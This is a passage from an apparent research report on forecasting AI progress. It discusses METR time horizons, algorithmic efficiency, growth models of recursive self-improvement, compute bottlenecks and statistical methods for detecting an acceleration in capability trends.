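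The exponential growth in hours is still a finding, not an artefact of how METR chose its tasks. If METR had spaced them evenly in hours, the percentages would have followed a different path, but a model that could do eight-hour tasks would still have had a horizon of about eight hours. The finding does not show whether hours or percentage points come closer to measuring ability.

The size of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 depends on the scale used. Their 50% horizons were 293 and 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to hours, Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes, more than the 293 minutes gained from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If ability instead grows equally with each doubling of the horizon, Opus 4.6 added 1.3 doublings, or about 8 percentage points on METR's suite. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so progress from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was 6.2 doublings, or about 37 points,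 and Opus 4.6 added roughly a fifth as much.

A large last step is no more an objection to hours than it is to computing power. A better argument for taking logarithms is that when several people do the same task, their times tend to differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes. Psychologists who study response times therefore often use a formula in which the logarithm of the time equals the task's difficulty minus the person's ability. If a task that is one unit harder takes everyone twice as long, an AI that manages tasks one unit harder every 3.6 months will double its time horizon every 3.6 months. Its ability would be rising in a straight line, and the exponential growth in its time horizon would come from how human working time increases with difficulty.

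The main reply is that employers pay for working time. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, an agent that completes a 12-hour task saves $1,200, and one that completes a 5-hour task saves $500. In this sense the time horizon measures something that grows exponentially, whether or not intelligence does.

The reply holds for the value of a single completed task, but an agent's total value also depends on how many such tasks exist and whether employers can split them up. An employer who can divide a 12-hour job into four independent 3-hour jobs does not need an agent with a 12-hour horizon. METR tries to exclude such jobs from its suite, and would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But much of the work employers pay for is divisible.

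METR also warns that its task times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knows the code may be far quicker. If that employee needs one hour for a task that METR puts at ten, an agent that completes it saves the employer one hour of pay.

### Why the newest models are harder to measure

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues examine public models for abilities that could speed up AI development. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the update includes a new index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. A forecaster who switches from hours to an index has to ask again whether the index's points are equal units.

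The older suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that METR more often has to guess how long people take to complete them. The bottom of the interval is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the top is more than 13 times that estimate. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the interval spans about 13 months of progress.

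In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its task suite. The same page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR publishes an estimate for a public model once it has one it is confident in, but it also skips some releases because it lacks the staff to test them, so a missing estimate does not necessarily mean that a model was too capable for the tests to measure.

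Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for ones that take people between 16 hours and five days. These are expensive, because four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of skilled work. A hundred such tasks would take up to 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Adding tasks can also change what the time horizon measures, and METR acknowledged a slight change when it enlarged the suite in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A forecast about the time horizon should therefore name the version of the suite.

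The same critique argues that much of the practical improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from better scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and faults METR for not testing them. That complaint is out of date, since METR's *Notes* include measurements from February 2026 that used both. But scaffolds still matter for a forecast, because the time horizon depends on both the model and the scaffold, and a better scaffold could lengthen it without a better model.

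The November update also includes more open-ended work that no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train their models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, so progress on those problems may be a poor guide to progress in other parts of research. AI research also involves choosing what to investigate next, and it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was good.

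Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI gave tasks from its staff's work to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how well AI handles tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, Naam finds that horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR-style horizons from ECI scores instead of measuring them. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80%, and its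 80% horizon would be a poor measure of its ability.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, AI's horizon on real work would trail its horizon on METR's tasks by only about 18 months, or roughly five doublings at 3.6 months each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, but if the difference persists, the doubling time for real research will be longer than the one on METR's suite, and forecasters cannot correct for that by adding a fixed delay.

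### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what AI researchers directly try to improve. If a new method reaches a fixed level of capability with a tenth of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple version based on GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They ask how much training time it takes to match GPT-2's loss, its average error in predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is a little over 2.5-fold a year, or one doubling about every nine months. (The threefold yearly growth that they assume elsewhere would have produced a factor of nearly 2,200.)

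This number does not measure growth in intelligence, because a laboratory that trains GPT-2 with a 700th of the original effort still has a model only as capable as GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller measure would also account for what models can do besides predict text, and for the scale at which they are trained.

Some inventions help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the LSTM, the standard neural network design for language before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute companies used in 2017.

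The rate of progress then depends on the starting method. Suppose a new algorithm needs half as much compute as the old one to reach a low level of performance, a quarter as much to reach a medium level and an eighth as much to reach a high level. A laboratory adopts it and invents nothing else, but a growing budget lets it train to the low level in the first year, the medium level in the second and the high level in the third.

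| Year | Efficiency gain over the old algorithm | Efficiency gain over the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |

Algorithmic progress is exponential in one column and zero in the other, with no disagreement about the facts.

Gundlach and colleagues think something like this happened. They tried to explain a widely used estimate, published by Ho and others in 2024, that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed later improvements from a small Transformer one at a time, they found that most had improved efficiency less than twofold. The improvements also overlapped, so the measured advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold, not the 21.7-fold they got by multiplying the separate gains. Even after allowing for inventions they did not test, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain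 at small scale.

At the scale of 2023, they can account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data make up 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms, and both help more as compute grows. The result relies on a long extrapolation, since the Transformers they tested had at most 29 million parameters. It matters for forecasts of recursive self-improvement because self-sustaining acceleration has to occur with training compute held fixed. If past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, their growth rate overstates what better ideas alone would have achieved.

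Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is meant to describe the best models of the day. If a company uses four times as much compute as last year and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute has risen twelvefold, meaning it would have needed twelve times last year's compute to get the same result with last year's methods. Unlike efficiency at a fixed level of capability, effective compute rises when models become more capable.

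But simple multiplication works only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. If the new algorithms are three times as efficient for small models and six times as efficient for large ones, the same company's effective compute has grown either 12-fold or 24-fold, depending on the model size at which efficiency was measured. Effective compute is also still an input, the amount of compute last year's methods would have needed for the same result. Converting it into intelligence requires a separate law, such as Redwood Research's rough estimate of one human standard deviation for every tenfold increase.

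### Prediction loss, cost and revenue

Researchers can measure prediction loss directly, without choosing tasks or timing people. The rate of improvement they find depends heavily on whether they first subtract the permanent part of the loss, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9. A fall from 2.9 to 2.4 is a 17% improvement in the raw loss, but a 50% improvement after subtracting 1.9 from both figures.

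The main distortion is that the loss is an average over all the text. A model can lower it by getting better at predicting common phrases, while a large gain in mathematical skill may hardly change it if the text contains little mathematics. After a language model has learned to predict text, companies also train it by rewarding correct solutions, which can make it much better at solving problems but no better at predicting ordinary text.

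The cost of completing a task is closer to what a user cares about. It also accounts for the fact that many agents do better with a larger budget. METR's *Notes* include a survey by Cunningham of ways to compare agents when performance varies with expenditure. However, the cost per task can fall without any gain in intelligence, for example when chips become cheaper or a company cuts its profit margin.

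The figure also depends on what counts as completing the task. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. If a solution that passes costs $5, one that the maintainers would accept costs about $10, plus the time they spend identifying the acceptable ones.

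Revenue reflects every use of AI that customers pay for, including those no benchmark covers. Its main distortion is that it depends on a model's price and on how many people have heard of it, as well as on the model's quality. A company that halves its price and sells three times as much earns 50% more from an unchanged model. Conversely, if three companies release equally good models in the same month, competition may force each to cut its price, and revenue can fall just as capability jumps. A model that is only slightly better than its rivals may also win most of the customers and so earn far more than they do.

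## Choosing a growth model and stating its parameters

A forecaster who has settled on a quantity, such as algorithmic efficiency, still has to say how it will grow. Forecasts of recursive self-improvement assume that the pace of progress depends on how much progress there has already been, because better AI does more or better research. A growth model turns that assumption into an equation. The most common one is

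dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the quantity, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k sets the overall pace, and r determines the shape of the curve. When A doubles, its speed changes by a factor of 2^r. The next doubling also has twice as far to go, since the step from 2 to 4 is twice as big as the step from 1 to 2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Kind of growth | Successive doublings, in months |
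|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 0.5 | Between linear and exponential | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | Infinite in month 41 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 2 | Infinite in month 24 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

Any r above 1 leads to a finite-time singularity, because doubling times that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite total. But the date is very sensitive to r. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r is 1.1, the singularity is about 15 years away, which leaves plenty of time for factors outside the equation to affect growth.

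### When AI supplies the research labour

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University derives r from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each.

- λ accounts for *duplicated effort*. It is at most 1, where twice as many researchers get twice as much done. If λ is 0.5, they get only 1.4 times as much done, because they repeat each other's work or have to coordinate.
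- β measures how quickly *ideas get harder to find*. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes twice as much research as the last. If β is 0.5, it takes 1.4 times as much.

With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, percentage growth keeps slowing. But suppose AI does all the research and A is the efficiency with which it runs. The amount of AI labour is then L = KA, where K is the computing power available for it. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

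dA/dt = δ K^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

so if K stays fixed, r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β.

For example, suppose λ is 0.8. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which then does 1.74 times as much useful research. If β is 0.5, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, so it takes less time, and r is 1.3. If β is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes more time, and r is 0.8. The earlier example, with doublings of 12, 18 and 27 months, corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of about 1.58.

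Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion". After ten doublings of efficiency, the laboratory can run about a thousand times as many copies of its AI researcher, but in this model the copies are no smarter. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Someone who uses this equation to forecast more AI labour still needs a further argument to forecast greater intelligence.

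How much the extra copies achieve depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, a thousand copies do only about 32 times as much as one. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase capability, which amounts to expecting a low λ.

### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues put capability into the model explicitly. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find further algorithmic improvements. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. To get the strength of a loop, multiply the elasticities along it. With staff and compute held fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates if

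self-feedback + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvements) > 1

"Improvements" here means the amount efficiency rises each year. The self-feedback term, 1 − β in Jones's equation, is the direct effect of past progress on new improvements. The threshold is 1 because percentage growth speeds up only if the yearly improvement rises by more than one percent for each one percent rise in efficiency.

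| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of 1% more efficiency on yearly improvement | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Effect of 1% more efficiency on capability | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Effect of 1% more capability on yearly improvement | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Total | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.2 |
| Successive doublings, in months | 12, 13.8, 15.8 | 12, 10.4, 9.1 |

In both cases AI helps to improve AI. If the elasticities stay constant, the total is r. But they may well change, so a total above 1 today does not guarantee that acceleration will continue.

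### What one ECI point has to achieve

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, experiments and AI labour into a single measure of research effort. They then rewrite the condition as a requirement that the product of three numbers exceed 1.

The *return to research* is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort is one percent higher. In Jones's terms it is λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by comparing growth rates. They put it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, as have staff and computing power.

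The estimate of the *effect of efficiency on capability* comes from the relationship between models' training compute and their ECI scores. A tenfold increase in compute goes with a gain of about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

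They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining parameter, the *effect of capability on research effort*, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

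The effect is in percent per point because the ECI's zero is arbitrary. With capability defined as the exponential of the score, a one-point gain is the same proportional gain wherever the zero is. If Epoch AI doubled the number of points between any two models, the threshold would fall to about 7.5% per point, but the same gain in efficiency would bring 13 points instead of 6.5, so the product would not change.

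The index cancels out completely only if both effects are measured over the same part of its scale. Here, one effect comes from a wide range of models and the other from recent ones. If a point near the top of the ECI represents a bigger advance than a point lower down, the 15% threshold could be wrong for the newest models.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual effect is a 9% productivity gain per point. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and they attribute to those points the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported, which is very likely too high. A 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to about fourfold.

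At 9%, one extra ECI point eventually leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.34 of another, and so on. The total is about 2.4 points, so the feedback more than doubles the original gain but then dies out. At 15%, every point would lead to another whole point.

### How firm the estimate is

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Even the return to research, which looks easier to estimate, could be well above or below 1. Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5-fold for the initial training of large models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. If research effort tripled every year, the first figure would raise the threshold to 18% per point, and the second would lower it to 7%, below the rough estimate of 9%.

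The estimated return also depends on how research effort is measured. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a report for Forethought, measure it by the number of human researchers and find that AI software is probably improving faster than effort is growing, which would put the return above 1. If efficiency triples in a year while staff doubles and computing power grows 3.3-fold, the return is 1.6 counting only staff and 0.9 counting only computing power. In a laboratory where AI does all the research and computing power is not a bottleneck, progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

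The recent effect may also be larger than the average of 9% per point. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent effect would have been about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 9% would have to be multiplied by only 1.7 to reach 15%. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method that gives results closer to his. It multiplies AI labour's share of research spending by γ, the extent to which better models can replace additional copies of a model, to get the effect of one point. Older data put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. If AI labour's share were a tenth, one point would raise research effort by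 only 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger, as Naam estimates. By this method, AI labour would have to make up at least half of research spending to reach the threshold.

No company publishes that share, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At $600 a day, that would be $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days. Cunningham and colleagues still think the share is probably small compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

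### Loops outside the laboratory

All these estimates hold outside inputs fixed, but better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these economic loops and the research loop add together. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops must add more than 0.4 for progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger of these economic loops to be slower. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes a broader version in which AI also speeds up other technologies and the production of goods and services.

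*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models loops between companies, in which laboratories learn from each other's advances. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal loop of strength 0.7, and advances at each feed into the other with strength 0.4. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a loop of strength 1.1. A forecaster therefore has to state whether the forecast covers one company or the whole industry, and whether it allows revenue to pay for more compute. An acceleration that depends on extra chips would not be self-sustaining in the sense used so far.

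### The time each generation takes

With dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If instead

dA/dt = A log A

then A squares at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. It outgrows every exponential and yet is finite on every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learned a little from each other. It is a narrow case, since growth at a rate of A(log A)² does reach a singularity, and duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily slow growth to an exponential or less.

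Ord has a more general objection to singularities. The equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the next, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a model before the model can help to build its successor. The generation time is how long it takes to go once round this loop. Here are two imaginary laboratories that both start with an efficiency of 1:

| Generation | Fixed generation time: month finished | Efficiency | Halving generation time: month finished | Efficiency |
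|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 64 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 1,024 | 11.25 | 5 |

At the laboratory with six-month generations, efficiency doubles, then quadruples, then rises eightfold. This growth is faster than exponential, but the laboratory completes only two generations a year, so efficiency is finite on every date. At the other laboratory, each generation adds 1 to efficiency, but generation times halve from 6 months to 3 to 1.5 and so on. These times add up to 12 months, so the laboratory would complete infinitely many generations, and reach infinite efficiency, within a year.

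Its twentieth generation would take about 30 seconds, including all design, training and testing. Efficiency would by then be only 21 times its starting level, but it would reach infinity in the next 30 seconds. The equation would have stopped describing a real laboratory long before then.

Ord proves that a singularity in such a model requires generation times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up without limit. Generation times of 6/n months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on) shrink towards zero, but their total is not finite, so they produce no singularity. Shrinking doubling times are not enough either, since the doubling time at the laboratory with six-month generations falls from 6 months to 3, 2 and 1.5 without leading to a singularity.

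Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent may be able to redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. If the generation time reaches a minimum and each generation multiplies efficiency by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, only faster. For example, if every generation doubles efficiency, shortening the generation time from six months to one month raises yearly growth from fourfold to 4,096-fold. Ord expects a plateau eventually, but warns that even a constant tenfold speedup, with no singularity, would compress a decade of progress into each year.

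Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with continuous equations that include a delay. If each gain produces another gain twice its size half a year later, extra progress can at most double every half-year, however many chips and researchers the laboratory adds. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, and his simulations are very sensitive to it. Raising it alone from 0.5 to 15 in his units cut the time between illustrative thresholds for human-level AI and superintelligence from 53 years to less than six months.

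Chalmers's proportionality thesis does not specify the generation time. Suppose a strong form of the thesis holds, in which every AI can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself on some ratio scale. If each generation takes six months, intelligence doubles about every 3.6 years. This growth is exponential, but the growth rate stays constant and is far below the recent growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

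The weaker form of the thesis, which covers only the capacity for design, implies an elasticity of 1 for one link of the loop. Progress can still slow, for example if λ is 0.8 and β is 1. To derive an explosion from this form of the thesis, a forecaster has to add values for λ, β and the generation time.

### Compute as a substitute or a bottleneck

The formula r = 1 + λ − β assumes that additional AI researchers can always find useful work. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and a thousand researchers with only enough chips for ten may spend most of their time waiting.

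Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck. This table gives total research effort when compute stays fixed and AI labour grows, assuming that the two start out equally important:

| Amount of labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
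| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) prove that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion is possible only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

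One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, uses spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments a company could run near the scale of its best models, instead of its compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion.

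The data also include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If that ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The underlying disagreement is about how much compute AI researchers would need for experiments. They might design experiments so carefully that they need fewer, or learn what they need from small ones. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test the ideas at full scale.

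Training compute could also be a bottleneck, because many past inventions helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 10 while better algorithms raise A from 5 to 10 to 20, capability rises from 50 to 100 and then stays there until the company gets more compute. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. With compute fixed, they might look for methods that work at the scale they have.

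A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe gives some direct evidence on the returns to additional AI labour. An AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% speedup. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This was a single run on one task, and a more capable model might have kept making progress for longer.

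### Data, friction and harder problems

Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement, described in Interconnects, is mostly a prediction about these parameters. He expects added agents to repeat work, which means a low λ. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which means a high β. In Lambert's experience, more than 90% of the work in the later stages of training goes into the last 1% to 3% of performance, so an agent that quickly makes the easy gains may leave most of the work undone.

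His point about narrow research concerns a different link, the one from efficiency to capability. An agent can lower a model's test loss without making the model more useful, and it can make a model better at some tasks without making it better at building its successor. Measured efficiency would then rise while its effect on capability fell. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, with little effect elsewhere. A forecaster should therefore say which capabilities the forecast covers.

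Willison quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, that is optimistic about β. It says that "compute multipliers" (presumably inventions that let a company get more out of the same compute) "stack", and that Claude will eventually find them by itself. But they could stack even if β is high. If each new invention makes training 10% more efficient on top of all the earlier ones, but takes twice as much research to find as the last, the gains multiply and progress still slows down. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many past improvements overlapped is another reason for caution.

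Naam objects that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. This is good evidence that β is positive, but it doesn't show whether λ is greater than β. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return to research is 1. If effort triples and efficiency rises tenfold, the return is 2.1, although keeping up the pace still takes exponentially more resources. Naam also argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. We would expect this if the loop's strength were below 1, because AI's help would then offset only part of the growing difficulty. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

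Data is another possible bottleneck. A model may need millions of examples of people doing a job before it can do it, and collecting them for every occupation could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines this and other objections and concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but probably would not stop it from accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering the text models first learn from is a one-time gain, whereas AI might help produce the problems and practice environments used later in training. This should be easiest where a computer can check the answers, so a shortage of data could also limit the acceleration to tasks of that kind.

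### Parameters to state

A forecast does not need every parameter below, but it should give a value or range for each one that its growth model uses.

| Parameter | Best current estimate | Observation that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effort, λ | At most 1 in Jones's equation; no good estimate for AI agents | How much more 100 agents achieve than 10 on the same research problem, with enough compute for all |
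| Return to research, λ/β | About 1; from 0.8 to 2.1 if research effort triples yearly and efficiency grows 2.5- to tenfold | Growth of algorithmic efficiency and of research spending, adjusted for prices, over the same years |
| Effect of one ECI point on research effort | About 9%, against a threshold of 15% (Cunningham and colleagues); Naam's estimate implies about 1.5% to 3% | A randomised trial in which research teams work with models of different capability |
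| Effect of efficiency on capability | About 15 ECI points for a tenfold gain | Scores of models trained with old and new methods at several levels of compute |
| AI labour's share of research spending | Unpublished; probably small but rising fast | Company accounts that separate staff, experiments and the cost of running AI researchers |
| Substitution between labour and compute, σ | 2.58 or about 0, depending on the model (Whitfill and Wu) | Progress of teams that receive different mixtures of researchers and compute |
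| Generation time and its minimum | No published measurement; Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year | Dates on which successive models begin training and start to help with research |
| Dependence on new data | No agreed estimate; Forethought expects a slowdown but not a stop | Progress on tasks with few examples and no automatic scoring |
| Level at which growth levels off | Unknown | Whether gains from the same research effort shrink faster than the model predicts |

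## Setting the baseline and detecting a change of pace

If the feedback loop is strong enough, AI progress should speed up. To find out whether it has, we have to compare the present rate with an earlier one, and the answer depends on which earlier period we choose. Suppose an index of a company's best model has these values every October:

| Year | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | |
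| 2023 | 108 | 8 |
| 2024 | 120 | 12 |
| 2025 | 138 | 18 |
| 2026 | 165 | 27 |

In the latest year the index rose by 27 points. Here is the slope ratio for four different baselines:

| Baseline | Points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2025 | 12.7 | 2.13 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 15 | 1.80 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 18 | 1.50 |
| Fastest year before AI helped much, if AI began to help in October 2024 | 12 | 2.25 |

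A company that had promised to take precautions once progress was "twice as fast" would have to act under the first and last baselines but not the other two. Each gain in the index is one and a half times the last, so the pace was rising all along and 2025 was not unusual. A longer baseline gives a higher multiple because it includes slower years.

### How to fit a break

Analysts usually look for a change of pace by fitting a broken line:

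score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time, T is the date of the break and a is the starting level. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. To estimate T as well, a computer tries many values and keeps the one whose line passes closest to the scores.

For example, suppose the best scores at six-month intervals are 100, 104, 108, 112, 120, 128 and 136. The best-fitting straight line rises 12 points a year and misses the scores by up to 3.4 points. A line that breaks at the fourth score passes through all seven, rising 8 points a year and then 16, so the slope ratio is 2.

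Real scores are noisy, and a broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because the analyst can adjust two more numbers. A slightly better fit is therefore weak evidence of a break. Analysts can penalise the extra numbers, or check whether the broken line also predicts scores they left out of the fit.

Ho and colleagues tested how soon this method could detect an acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the simulated benchmarks, estimated capability from the scores alone, and fitted a broken line to the estimates for the best models. They counted the acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, they could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

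Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long on average, but a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

The method also produced many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and suppose the method detects every real speedup. In 100 such cases there would be 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would raise the probability only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

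Detecting a change of pace within two to three months also requires many models. The simulation's example settings include 600 models over ten years, or about 15 every three months. No single company releases models that often, so a change of pace at one company should take longer to detect.

### The acceleration of 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real scores from 2023 onwards, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. The best models' rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to about 15.5 points a year on the ECI's present scale. The ratio of the two slopes, 1.95, was just below the twofold threshold they had set for a detection. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

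METR's task time horizon began growing faster at about the same time. Its doubling time fell from seven months to four, so the number of doublings per year rose by a factor of 1.75. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. The fitted break comes several months before these models became common, but the scores are noisy, so its date could easily be wrong by that much.

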